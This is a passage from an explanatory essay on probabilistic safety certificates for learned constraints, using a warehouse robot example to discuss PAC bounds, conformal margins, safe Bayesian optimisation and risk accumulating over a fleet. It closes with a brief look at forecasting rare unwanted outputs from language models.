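For the stopping distance in aisle 4, the bound works out as follows.

| ε | δ | Test stops needed | Bound for the next stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 2,995 | 0.051 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 6,905 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 13,809 | 0.001001 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 27,618 | 0.001000 |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁶ | 138,149 | 0.000101 |

In the earlier example with a loss of 100 and a gain of 1, the robot could tolerate a doubt of at most about 0.0099. A certificate with 95 percent confidence, the usual standard in much of science, allows a doubt of 0.05, which is too high however small its ε is.

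The bound can be far too cautious if only the next stop matters. The next stop and the N test stops are all equally likely to be the longest, so the chance that the next one is longer than every test stop is at most 1/(N + 1). For a 0.001 chance of failure on the next stop, 999 test stops are enough. But that figure averages over lucky and unlucky data sets. The designers will rely on one clearance for thousands of trips, so an unlucky data set would raise the risk of failure on every trip. The extra stops that the bound requires make such a data set less likely.

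δ limits the chance that a test will accept a bad system, which is different from the chance that a certificate already in hand is wrong. A company that tests 1,000 dangerous designs at δ = 0.001 could expect to certify one. If it had no safe designs, every certificate it issued would be wrong. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the chance of certifying even one of the 1,000 would be at most 0.001.

### What "practical certainty" leaves out

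Researchers who use the scenario approach often choose δ so small that they stop worrying about it. Calafiore writes that values as low as 10⁻¹² are common and that the result then holds with "practical certainty". *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* describes δ as often "practically zero", with 10⁻⁶ as a common default. Wooding and colleagues, including Garatti and Campi, two of the theory's main developers, give 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ as typical choices. With δ this small, researchers treat the claim that the failure probability is at most ε as practically certain.

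Treating a high-confidence constraint as certain is easy to defend when δ is far below ε, because δ then makes almost no difference to the bound for the next case. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for reusing the same δ at several stages of a calculation, which could push the chance of an error above δ. But if δ is tiny, the total chance of an error stays small even across many certificates. If the robot's designers certify 200 constraints at δ = 10⁻⁶ each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is at most 0.0002.

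Past a certain point, though, raising confidence is a poor use of data. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the number of test stops to 27,618 but barely changes the bound of 0.001. If the designers keep δ at 10⁻⁶ and use the same 27,618 stops to lower ε, the bound falls to about 0.0005.

Treating the learned constraints as certain facts also doesn't reduce ε, and the ε values of the 200 constraints still add up even if every certificate is correct. "Certified with practical certainty" is easy to misread as "practically certain to be safe". Storing only "true" in a planner builds in the same error, because it drops the ε.

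A small δ also doesn't account for doubts about how the designers collected their sample. Suppose they ran all 13,809 stops in ten sessions, and every stop in a session shared the same floor conditions. If one session in a thousand has a dangerously slippery floor, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the ten had one. The designers would have 13,809 successful stops but only ten independent samples of floor conditions. The formula would still give δ = 10⁻⁶, because it assumes the stops are independent.

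In many engineering uses, a computer generates the scenarios from a distribution that the designers specify. Independence is then easy to arrange, and a δ of 10⁻¹² can be justified, but only for the simulated warehouse. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the simulator misrepresents the real warehouse, that probability is a billion times larger than δ. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a safety assessment can go wrong. A later section considers how to account for such errors.

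The design can also change the conditions it will face. In *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026), the distribution of scenarios depends on the decision already in force, so the guarantee for a new decision based on those scenarios covers only the old conditions. For example, if the robot slows down in aisle 4, people may start using the aisle as a shortcut, and earlier records would not include them.

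### One state or every state

A certificate can have 99.9 percent confidence at each state and still be certain to be wrong somewhere. Suppose there are 1,000 positions in aisle 4 and 1,000 equally likely data sets, each of which leads to a false guarantee at a different position. The guarantee at any given position then has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, but whichever data set the designers collect, the guarantee is false at exactly one position, just as exactly one ticket wins the lottery.

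*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Under a "state-pointwise" guarantee, for each state, with confidence 1 − δ, the next step from there is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Under a "state-uniform" guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, this holds for all the certified states at once. The second implies the first, but the lottery example shows that the first doesn't imply the second. With 1,000 positions, the designers could get a state-uniform guarantee from state-pointwise ones by using δ/1,000 at each position and adding up the chances of error. This doesn't work for a continuous aisle, which has infinitely many positions.

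The 2026 paper gets a state-uniform guarantee by assuming that the designers know the system's equations and lack only the distribution of the disturbances. They can then work out what each sampled disturbance would do at every state, and require h to satisfy the barrier condition at all of them. A fresh disturbance has at most an ε chance of breaking the condition anywhere. If h is linear in its m coefficients, this takes

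M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

disturbance samples, or 3,382 when ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and m = 10. The paper's state-pointwise method needs 45,618 samples for a function of similar complexity. It gives a weaker guarantee for more data, but it also works for functions that are not linear in their coefficients.

The state-uniform guarantee covers only the states where the learned h is positive, so its usefulness depends on how large that set is. In one of the paper's examples, a traditional method that protects against every possible disturbance certifies 45 percent of the safe region. Allowing a failure probability ε of 0.01 per step raises this to 65 percent, and allowing 0.5 raises it to 86 percent. In another example, the traditional method certifies nothing, while the data-driven one certifies about 73 percent at ε = 0.1. Because a safe step ends in another certified state, the guarantee can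 extend to k steps in a row, with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵏ that falls with each step.

A state-pointwise guarantee is enough if the designers choose the state before they see the data, for instance the spot where the robot leaves its charger every morning. A planner that uses the finished certificate to decide where to drive needs a stronger guarantee, because it may choose a position where the certificate is wrong.

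## What happens when a planner optimises against learned constraints?

A planner picks the best plan that its constraints allow, such as the fastest or shortest, so the constraint errors that affect its choice aren't a random sample. Suppose the warehouse robot has 1,000 candidate plans for a delivery, and a learned constraint marks each one as safe or unsafe. The constraint is right about 999 of them (99.9 percent), but it wrongly accepts a plan that cuts through a packing area where people work. That plan is the shortest, so the planner chooses it every time.

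This is to be expected. Designers need a rule against driving through the packing area because the route would otherwise be attractive, so a learned constraint that misses part of a danger zone often leaves an efficient plan available there.

Errors unrelated to the planner's objective can also cause trouble if many unsafe plans score better than any safe one. Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe shortcuts that all score better than any safe route, and the constraint wrongly accepts each one with an independent probability of 0.001. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, and the planner will then take an unsafe shortcut. By the union bound, the designers could keep this chance to at most 0.001 by reducing the error probability for each shortcut to one in a million. That approach doesn't work for a continuous range of speeds and routes, just as it doesn't for the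 positions in a continuous aisle.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

How much this matters depends partly on how the designers learned the constraint. Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from the shortcuts an expert avoids. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat this as a game between two programs. One looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The other changes the constraint to penalise that behaviour as much as possible relative to the expert's. The programs repeat these steps many times.

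The optimiser takes part in the training. If the current constraint leaves a gap that allows higher reward, the optimiser tends to find it, and the constraint learner can then close it. Kim and colleagues point out that the learned constraint only has to be right in the places where the robot will have a reason to go.

The method can also forbid too much, because demonstrations of a single task leave most of the environment unvisited. Kim and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From one task, the method learned walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining them didn't work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

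Kim and colleagues also prove that, with enough training tasks, the robot's average violation on new tasks from the same source is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the expert's. But that average can be low even if the robot drives straight through the packing area on a rare delivery.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level and aims to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The method estimates a probability distribution for how acceptable each path is and uses a cautious value from the lower end. With few demonstrations the constraint is very strict, and it loosens as more arrive. If the robot performs too poorly under the constraint, the designers know they need more demonstrations.

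At 70 percent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 percent in four of five simulated robot environments. The exception was a pendulum task on which other methods also did poorly. Raising the confidence reduced both violations and rewards. These confidence levels are far below 0.999. If the learned constraint is too lenient, the robot might break the true limit on every trip.

### Placing a trained model inside an optimisation problem

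In operations research, "constraint learning" usually means training a model on data and then using it as part of an optimisation problem. In one example, planners want the cheapest food basket that meets nutritional requirements and that people will want to eat. The nutritional requirements have formulas but palatability doesn't, so a model learns to predict it from scores for earlier baskets. The optimiser then looks for the cheapest basket with a high enough predicted score.

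*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) explains how a solver can optimise over a common type of neural network. Each neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. A solver can represent this with linear constraints and a variable that indicates whether the neuron is on or off. After training has set the network's weights using a fixed set of inputs, the solver keeps those weights fixed and changes the inputs, which may take it outside the training data.

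In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues warn that optimisers look for extreme points and can systematically exploit small errors in the model. They describe an earlier remedy from Maragno and colleagues' *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021), which trains several models on different resamples of the data and requires a plan to satisfy most of them. This often helps, but it has no formal guarantee, and the optimisation problem grows with every added model.

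Ovalle and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose the designers have a model that predicts the robot's stopping distance and test it on 199 new stops. They rank the errors from smallest to largest and use the 180th as the margin. If the next stop comes from the same source, there is at least a 90 percent chance that its error will be no larger than the margin. Ovalle and colleagues also train a second model to predict where the first will be less accurate, and widen the margin there.

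The method was tested on 100 versions each of a chemical reactor problem and the food basket problem. In both, it met the target of at least 90 percent of the chosen plans satisfying the true constraint. In the food basket test, however, the "true" palatability came from another neural network, because no formula or simulator was available.

Ovalle and colleagues' proof assumes that, among plans with the same true status (acceptable or unacceptable), the margin is equally likely to cover the model's error whether or not the optimisation problem allows the plan. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if plans with too small a margin are overrepresented in the allowed region.

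### When the margin fails at the chosen plan

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that covering random cases doesn't by itself limit how often the chosen plan violates the constraint. In a warehouse version of its example, let u be the robot's load and v its speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose a plan is safe if u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint omits the load and requires only v ≤ 1.

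If loads and speeds are spread evenly, a 90 percent margin is about 0.9, which tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1. Every job rewards speed, so the planner always chooses v = 0.1. On jobs that also reward heavy loads, it chooses u = 1, which brings the total to 1.1 and breaks the limit. If 30 percent of jobs reward heavy loads, 30 percent of the plans are unsafe. A 99 percent margin cuts the speed to 0.01 and the total to 1.01, so the same 30 percent of plans still break the limit, though by less.

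Thind and colleagues used simulations of two chemical plants and the Hanoi water network to test a margin designed to cover 90 percent of random cases, with five runs of 200 optimisation problems for each system. The margin covered between 88.9 and 94.0 percent of random cases, but it barely reduced the share of chosen plans that violated the true constraint. That share fell from 48.8 to 48.5 percent in one plant, from 36.6 to 35.2 percent in the other, and from 50.7 to 48.5 percent in the water network. In six of the 15 runs, there were slightly more violations with the margin than without it.

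A separate experiment tested whether the models were simply bad near the boundary of the allowed region by comparing the chosen plans with random points equally close to it. In almost every run where a comparison was possible, the margin covered the chosen plans less often than the random points, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In one run it covered only 17 percent of the chosen plans. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimiser away from the boundary, coverage eventually reached 100 percent in 28 of the 30 runs. These results are good evidence that the optimiser's choices caused the problem.

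Learned constraints can also fail by being too strict. In a small robot simulation in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), one planner used a constraint model trained on only half of the workspace. It stopped short of its goal because the model predicted dangers that weren't there. Another planner had perfect constraints but a wrong model of the robot's speed, and it violated the constraints in three of five runs. Designers therefore need to test the whole planner, including its model of how the robot moves.

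### Testing the plans the optimiser chooses

Thind and colleagues address this by calibrating the constraint on the optimiser's own plans. They choose a margin using one set of jobs, then keep it fixed while they run the optimiser on 300 new jobs. A simulator checks each chosen plan against the true constraint. This is a PAC guarantee in which a fresh case is a new job together with the plan the optimiser chooses for it.

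They aimed for a violation rate of at most 12 percent. They tested 40 margins and allowed a total probability of 0.05 that any certificate would be wrong, using the union bound to divide this into 0.00125 per margin. A margin passed if at most 19 of its 300 plans violated the constraint. They then rechecked 30 of the margins on 200 new jobs each. Violation rates were at most 5 percent for the 22 that had passed and between 13 and 20 percent for the eight that had failed.

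They also compared several ways of correcting the learned constraint that reduced performance by about the same amount. The table shows the share of chosen plans that violated the true constraint, averaged over up to five runs. The last column is for a correction trained on errors on plans the optimiser had chosen.

| Test problem | Ovalle and colleagues' margin | Several models | Correction trained on chosen plans |
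| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methane reactor | 33% | 27% | 7% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Hanoi water network | 44% | 7% | 10% |

Ovalle and colleagues' margin did much worse here than in their own tests, and worse than using several models, a method that has no guarantee. Thind and colleagues' comparison used different objectives and learned models, so it doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong. But it does suggest that designers should check the independence assumption for each application.

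Testing chosen plans requires a simulator or experiment that can show whether they violate the real constraint. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 of these checks. The certificate applies only to the same optimiser and mix of jobs. If the warehouse starts handling heavier goods, the planner may exploit an error that its earlier plans did not reach. A 12 percent violation rate would also be far too high for a robot working near people. Certifying a rate of at most 0.001 with 95 percent confidence would take 2,995 jobs without a violation, the same number as for the test stops.

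### Safe Bayesian optimisation

The designers may also have to learn a constraint while the robot is operating. Suppose they want to tune its brakes by trying different settings, and every trial must leave at least 0.2 metres between the robot and a barrier. Safe Bayesian optimisation methods address this problem. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015.

SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe. After each trial, a Gaussian process estimates the result μ(x) for every setting x, along with an uncertainty σ(x). The algorithm draws a band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β controls the width. It tries a new setting only if the bottom of the band at a nearby safe setting, minus the most the result could change between the two, is above the safety threshold.

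The proof of safety requires the true function to stay inside the band everywhere and at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that achieves this:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

Here R limits the measurement noise, λ is the assumed noise variance, K records how similar the tested settings are to one another, and I is the identity matrix. B is an upper bound on the function's "RKHS norm", which roughly measures how large and wiggly the function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from realistic engineering knowledge. As far as they know, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proper band with a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4, which means the proof no longer applies.

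They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times per function. The methods that calculated β from B used δ = 0.01. "Final performance" is 0 percent at the safety threshold and 100 percent at the best possible result.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
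| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below the guaranteed limit of 1 percent, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and one function had violations in 1,338 of its 10,000 runs. The δ in the formula accounts for unlucky measurements but not for a wrong B. Choosing a very high B isn't a good solution either, since setting it to twice the true value prevented more than two thirds of runs from starting.

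LoSBO, the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, doesn't use the band to decide what is safe. It relies on a limit E on the measurement noise and a limit L on how fast the result can change between settings. If a trial at one setting gives a result y, another setting at distance d is safe when

y − E − L·d ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. For example, suppose a test stop leaves 0.5 metres of clearance, the measurement could be wrong by 0.05 metres, and each step on the brake dial changes the clearance by at most 0.1 metres. The designers can then move up to (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.2)/0.1, or 2.5 steps. If both limits are right, every trial is certain to be safe. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make them dangerous.

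This replaces one assumed number with two others that are easier for engineers to understand but still not easy to find. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which the robot's designers couldn't do, and added 10 percent. Estimating L from trials wouldn't solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

Other researchers have tried to estimate B from data. *PACSBO* (2024) removes the need to know it in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Other recent methods still assume B is known. One of them, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argues that some such assumption is unavoidable, because no behaviour can be certified as safe if the robot's movements could be anything. That seems right,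 but it makes it more important to choose assumptions that someone can check.

### Tightening limits and dividing a risk budget

Designers can soundly give a planner hard constraints when the outcome is uncertain. They start with a chance constraint, which requires a limit to hold with at least a given probability. They then tighten the limit enough to cover the uncertainty, and the planner treats the tighter limit as certain.

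Suppose the robot must stop within 2 metres and stay within its lane. Its actual stopping distance differs from the planned one by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Its sideways position has a similar error with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. If the planner used the full 2 metres, the robot would overrun on half its stops.

The designers set a risk budget of 0.001 for breaking either limit during one stop. The union bound lets them divide it between the two limits however they like.

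| Risk for stopping | Risk for lane position | Stopping margin | Lane margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.329 m | 0.066 m |
| 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.312 m | 0.074 m |

With an equal division, the planner receives the hard constraint "plan to stop within 1.671 metres". The second division makes sense if stopping distance is what slows the robot down, because it gives the robot 17 more millimetres to stop in exchange for 8 millimetres of lane width.

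The assumption about the shape of the errors matters much more than the division. If the designers knew only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality would require a stopping margin of 4.47 metres for a risk of 0.0005, and no plan could satisfy the 2-metre limit. The safety guarantee depends on the normal distribution here, as it depends on B in SafeOpt, and the designers need evidence that the errors are normally distributed.

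The margin must also be large enough for the plan the planner chooses. If braking errors are larger at high speed and the planner prefers high speeds, a standard deviation averaged over all speeds will be too small. The designers could use the largest standard deviation at any permitted speed, or measure the errors on plans the planner has chosen.

The designers can make a numerical constraint more reliable than 0.999 by tightening it, but this slows the robot. If they divided the same risk budget of 0.001 equally among 200 constraints with normal errors, each could have a risk of only 0.000005. Each would then need a margin of 4.42 standard deviations, compared with 3.09 if a single constraint had the whole budget. The increase is modest, but the calculation relies on the normal distribution being accurate for errors so rare that 13,809 test stops would probably not include one.

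## How do errors add up over repeated use and many deployments?

Suppose the robot's designers have reduced the chance of a collision to one in a million per trip, and the company runs 1,000 robots that each make 100 trips a day. After 100 days, the fleet has made ten million trips. If each trip carries a fresh, independent risk, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995,

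or 99.995 percent, and the expected number of collisions is ten. To keep the chance of any collision in those 100 days to 0.001, the designers would need a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ per trip. Certifying that from test trips alone, with δ = 10⁻⁶, would take 138 billion trips without a failure. The whole fleet would need almost 3,800 years to make them.

Not every doubt grows with use. The aisle 4 limit is either right or wrong, and a credence of 0.999 in it doesn't fall just because the robot drives down the aisle again. A PAC certificate contains both kinds of doubt. The robot faces ε afresh on every use, while δ concerns data that the designers collected once. If we assume the worst, that a constraint with a false certificate fails immediately, the chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is at most

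δ + (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ).

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure, at most |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 |
| 100,000 | 0.096 |
| 1 million | 0.632 |
| 10 million | 0.99995 |

For a single use, almost all of the doubt comes from δ. At about 1,000 uses, δ and ε contribute equally, and after that ε contributes more. Designers who expect heavy use should use most of their data to lower ε.

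### A finite budget for endless use

Any fixed risk per use, however small, eventually adds up to more than the designers can allow, but the total can stay within their limit if the risk shrinks fast enough with each use. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so if the designers allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at step t, the total over infinitely many steps is δ. With δ = 0.001, the allowed probability is 0.00061 at step 1, 0.0000061 at step 10 and 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ at step 1,000. The first ten steps account for 94 percent of δ.

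Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, use this series to prove that a program can respect constraints while it is still learning about them. One of their examples is a rover on Mars that knows how its actions will move it but has to learn how valuable and how hazardous each place is. Their algorithm estimates the average cost of each action in each state, adds a margin, and plans as if the higher figure were true. At step t the margin is

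√( ln(SA(m + 1)π²t³/(3δ)) / (2N) ),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of constraints and N the number of times the rover has tried that action in that state. Costs range from 0 to 1.

The proof adds up the chances of error in four stages:

1. Take one state, one action, one quantity (the reward or one of the m costs) and one value of N. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean, gives an error chance of at most 6δ/(SA(m + 1)π²t³).
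2. N could be any number from 1 to t. Adding up these t possibilities changes t³ to t².
3. Adding up all SA combinations of state and action and all m + 1 quantities leaves 6δ/(π²t²).
4. Adding up all values of t gives δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every margin is large enough at every step. Covering every step widens the margins only slightly, because t appears only inside a logarithm. Take a warehouse with 100 positions, five actions, three constraints and δ = 0.001. If the robot has tried an action 1,000 times in one position, the margin for that action there is 0.147 at step 10,000 and 0.169 at step one million. If it has tried the action 10,000 times by step one million, the margin is 0.053.

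The method works because the doubt is about estimates, which improve as data accumulate. Setting a smaller budget for each trip doesn't make the brakes more reliable. With δ = 0.001, the budget for trip one million would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, but brakes that fail once in a million trips will still have a one in a million chance of failing on that trip.

Zheng and Ratliff's constraints also limit average cost over the long run, so a rover that satisfies them may still visit a hazardous place now and then. The proof assumes, among other things, that how each action moves the rover is known for certain and that the rover starts with a safe way to explore.

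### One certificate or a thousand

The company could copy one certificate with δ = 0.001 to 1,000 identical robots, in which case a false certificate would be false for all of them. Or it could test every robot separately and earn 1,000 independent certificates. The table compares these policies in the worst case that δ allows. A robot is "uncovered" if its real failure probability is above the certified ε.

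| | One certificate, copied | 1,000 separate certificates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that at least one robot is uncovered | 0.1% | 63% |
| Expected number uncovered | 1 | 1 |
| Average number uncovered, if any are | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Chance that ten or more are uncovered | 0.1% | About 1 in 9 million |

The expected number of bad robots is the same under both policies. With separate certificates, the company will probably have a bad robot or two, while with a copied certificate it will probably have none, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the whole fleet is bad. If the harm from each robot simply adds up, the policies are equally good. A company that could survive a few accidents but not hundreds should prefer separate certificates, while one that cannot accept even a single bad robot should prefer the copy.

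Separate certificates also require a lot of testing. With ε = 0.001, each takes 6,905 test stops, or 6.9 million for the fleet. If the robots are identical, the designers could instead pool those stops into one certificate with the same δ and an ε of about one in a million. That seems a much better use of the data, but the designers would then also be treating it as certain that the robots are identical, which becomes less true as tyres and brakes wear at different rates.

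A shared mistake shows up sooner in a fleet than in a single robot. Suppose an error in the aisle 4 limit causes an overrun on one trip in 10,000. One robot making 100 trips a day would take about 100 days, on average, to have its first overrun. The fleet of 1,000 would have about ten on the first day. The company would find the mistake quickly, but ten overruns near people is a lot of danger to accept for finding it. It could start with ten robots, which would have an overrun about every ten days, and add the rest later. This only helps if someone collects the logs in one place and can correct every copy.

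### Staying safe forever

If a robot has at least an ε chance of failing at every step, whatever happened before, its chance of staying safe for k steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers systems in which the next state depends on the current state and a random disturbance. It proves that the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state unless the safe region contains a "robust invariant set", a set of states that the system can't leave under any permitted disturbance. If the region does contain one, the chance is positive from at least one starting state.

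For example, suppose the robot must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step, its steering halves its distance from the centre, and then an uneven floor pushes it sideways by up to 0.4 metres. Even from the edge of the lane, it can end up at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 metres from the centre, so it never leaves. If the pushes can reach 0.6 metres, three 0.6-metre pushes in the same direction take it from the centre to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05 metres. From anywhere in the lane, some sequence of pushes can force the robot out, and it is certain to leave eventually.

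The general argument is similar. If there is no robust invariant set, then from every state in the safe region, some sequence of permitted disturbances leads out of it. The theorem assumes that every part of the permitted range has a positive probability, that the equations of motion are known and continuous, and that the safe region and the range of disturbances are closed and bounded. It follows that, from anywhere in the region, the chance of leaving within some fixed number of steps is at least some positive number p. The chance of staying in the region for k such periods is then at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

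"Eventually" may be a long time, though. If only one push in 1,000 is strong enough and in the right direction, and the robot takes one step per second, three such pushes in a row would take about 30 years on average. A company that scraps its robots after ten years may reasonably accept safety that isn't permanent.

For systems that do have a robust invariant set, Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a certificate. They first compute such a set from the equations and the permitted range. They then use sampled disturbances to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of the system reaching the set within K steps without leaving the safe region is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. Because the system stays in the set once it gets there, the same bound applies to the probability of staying safe forever, and it does not fall as the system keeps operating.

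In their first example, the robust invariant set covers 10 percent of the safe region. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, the method raises the certified share to about 87 percent, though with weaker guarantees at states further from the set. From one starting state, the chance of staying safe forever is at least 0.97², or 0.9409. An earlier method by the same three researchers and Dominik Wagner guarantees only 0.97ᵏ for k steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps. On all nine test systems, the region where the new method guarantees at least a 0.8 chance of staying safe forever was larger than the robust invariant set.

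The proof of permanent safety depends on the permitted range of disturbances, which the method treats as certain. "No push moves the robot more than 0.4 metres" is the sort of claim that designers learn from experience and then treat as a certain fact. Suppose that in any given second there is a one in a million chance that a passing pallet truck knocks the robot further than that. A full day of testing would have a 92 percent chance of including no such knock, but ten million seconds of operation, or about 116 days, would almost certainly include at least one, and the proof would not cover it.

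### Dividing a budget over time steps

Most motion planners aim only to keep the robot safe for the next few seconds, and many set their safety margins by conformal prediction. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes a planner that predicts where other moving agents will be at each of the next several steps, draws a region around each prediction, and avoids all of these regions. It bounds the chance of an error at any step by adding up the chances of error at each step.

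Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a total risk budget of 0.05, split equally so that each step gets 0.0025. The designers then need at least 399 recorded trips to calibrate the margins, compared with 19 for a single step at 0.05. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, the margin grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations.

This is usually more cautious than the budget requires, because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together. If a pedestrian turns left when the model expected her to go straight on, the predictions for the next ten steps will probably all be wrong, and the sum counts them as ten separate mistakes. In the extreme case where all 20 steps fail together or not at all, the real risk is 0.0025, a twentieth of the budget. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* acknowledges that the method may be conservative and suggests adaptive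 methods as a remedy.

The extra caution can slow the robot down. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) proves that larger margins can never get the robot to its goal sooner, since any plan that satisfies the larger margins also satisfies the smaller ones. Its planner has limited computing power, so it uses an accurate predictor that needs more computation where that improves safety most, and a less demanding one elsewhere. Better predictions allow smaller margins without using more of the risk budget.

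Another solution is to calibrate the whole trip at once. The designers record the largest error at any step on each of 199 past trips and use the 190th smallest as the margin for every step. The next trip then has at least a 95 percent chance of staying within the margin throughout, without dividing the 5 percent risk among the steps. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does something similar for errors in the model of the robot. It measures the gap between the planned and actual trajectories, tightens the constraints by that much, and plans with the tightened constraints.

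Designers sometimes want different margins at different steps. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares the two approaches in a four-step example. Calibrating the largest error gave slightly smaller margins overall, but they were the same at every step. Dividing the risk budget was slightly more cautious but let the designers choose how much risk to allow at each step. Three different divisions all gave an average risk of about 0.06 for the trajectory, with quite different margins at the individual steps.

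*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the planner make this choice by selecting a confidence level for each step, above a fixed minimum. The paper then proves a safety guarantee for the whole trajectory based on the separate levels. If the total error probability is limited to 0.05, the planner could allow 0.01 for each of four steps through a narrow doorway, as long as the other 16 steps together add no more than 0.01.

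"95 percent safe" describes a single plan, so whichever method the designers use, they still have to add up the errors over many plans. An eight-hour shift contains 1,440 plans of 20 seconds each. If each has a 0.05 chance of a prediction error larger than its margin, there will be 72 such errors per shift on average. Most won't cause a collision, because the pedestrian also has to be in the way.

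The plans also share their calibration data. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* notes that its probability covers the calibration data and the new case together. An unlucky data set would therefore make every later trip riskier, as with the test stops. With 199 calibration trips, the real coverage typically differs from 95 percent by about 1.5 percentage points.

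### Rare behaviour in language models

Companies that run large language models face the same arithmetic with much larger numbers. People send these models billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test what would happen in a much larger deployment. They start from the probability pᵢ that query i produces some unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The chance that n queries produce it at least once is

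1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if no single query is risky. With 500,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, it is 99.3 percent.

The worst queries in a deployment probably weren't in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. When they convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), the largest values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

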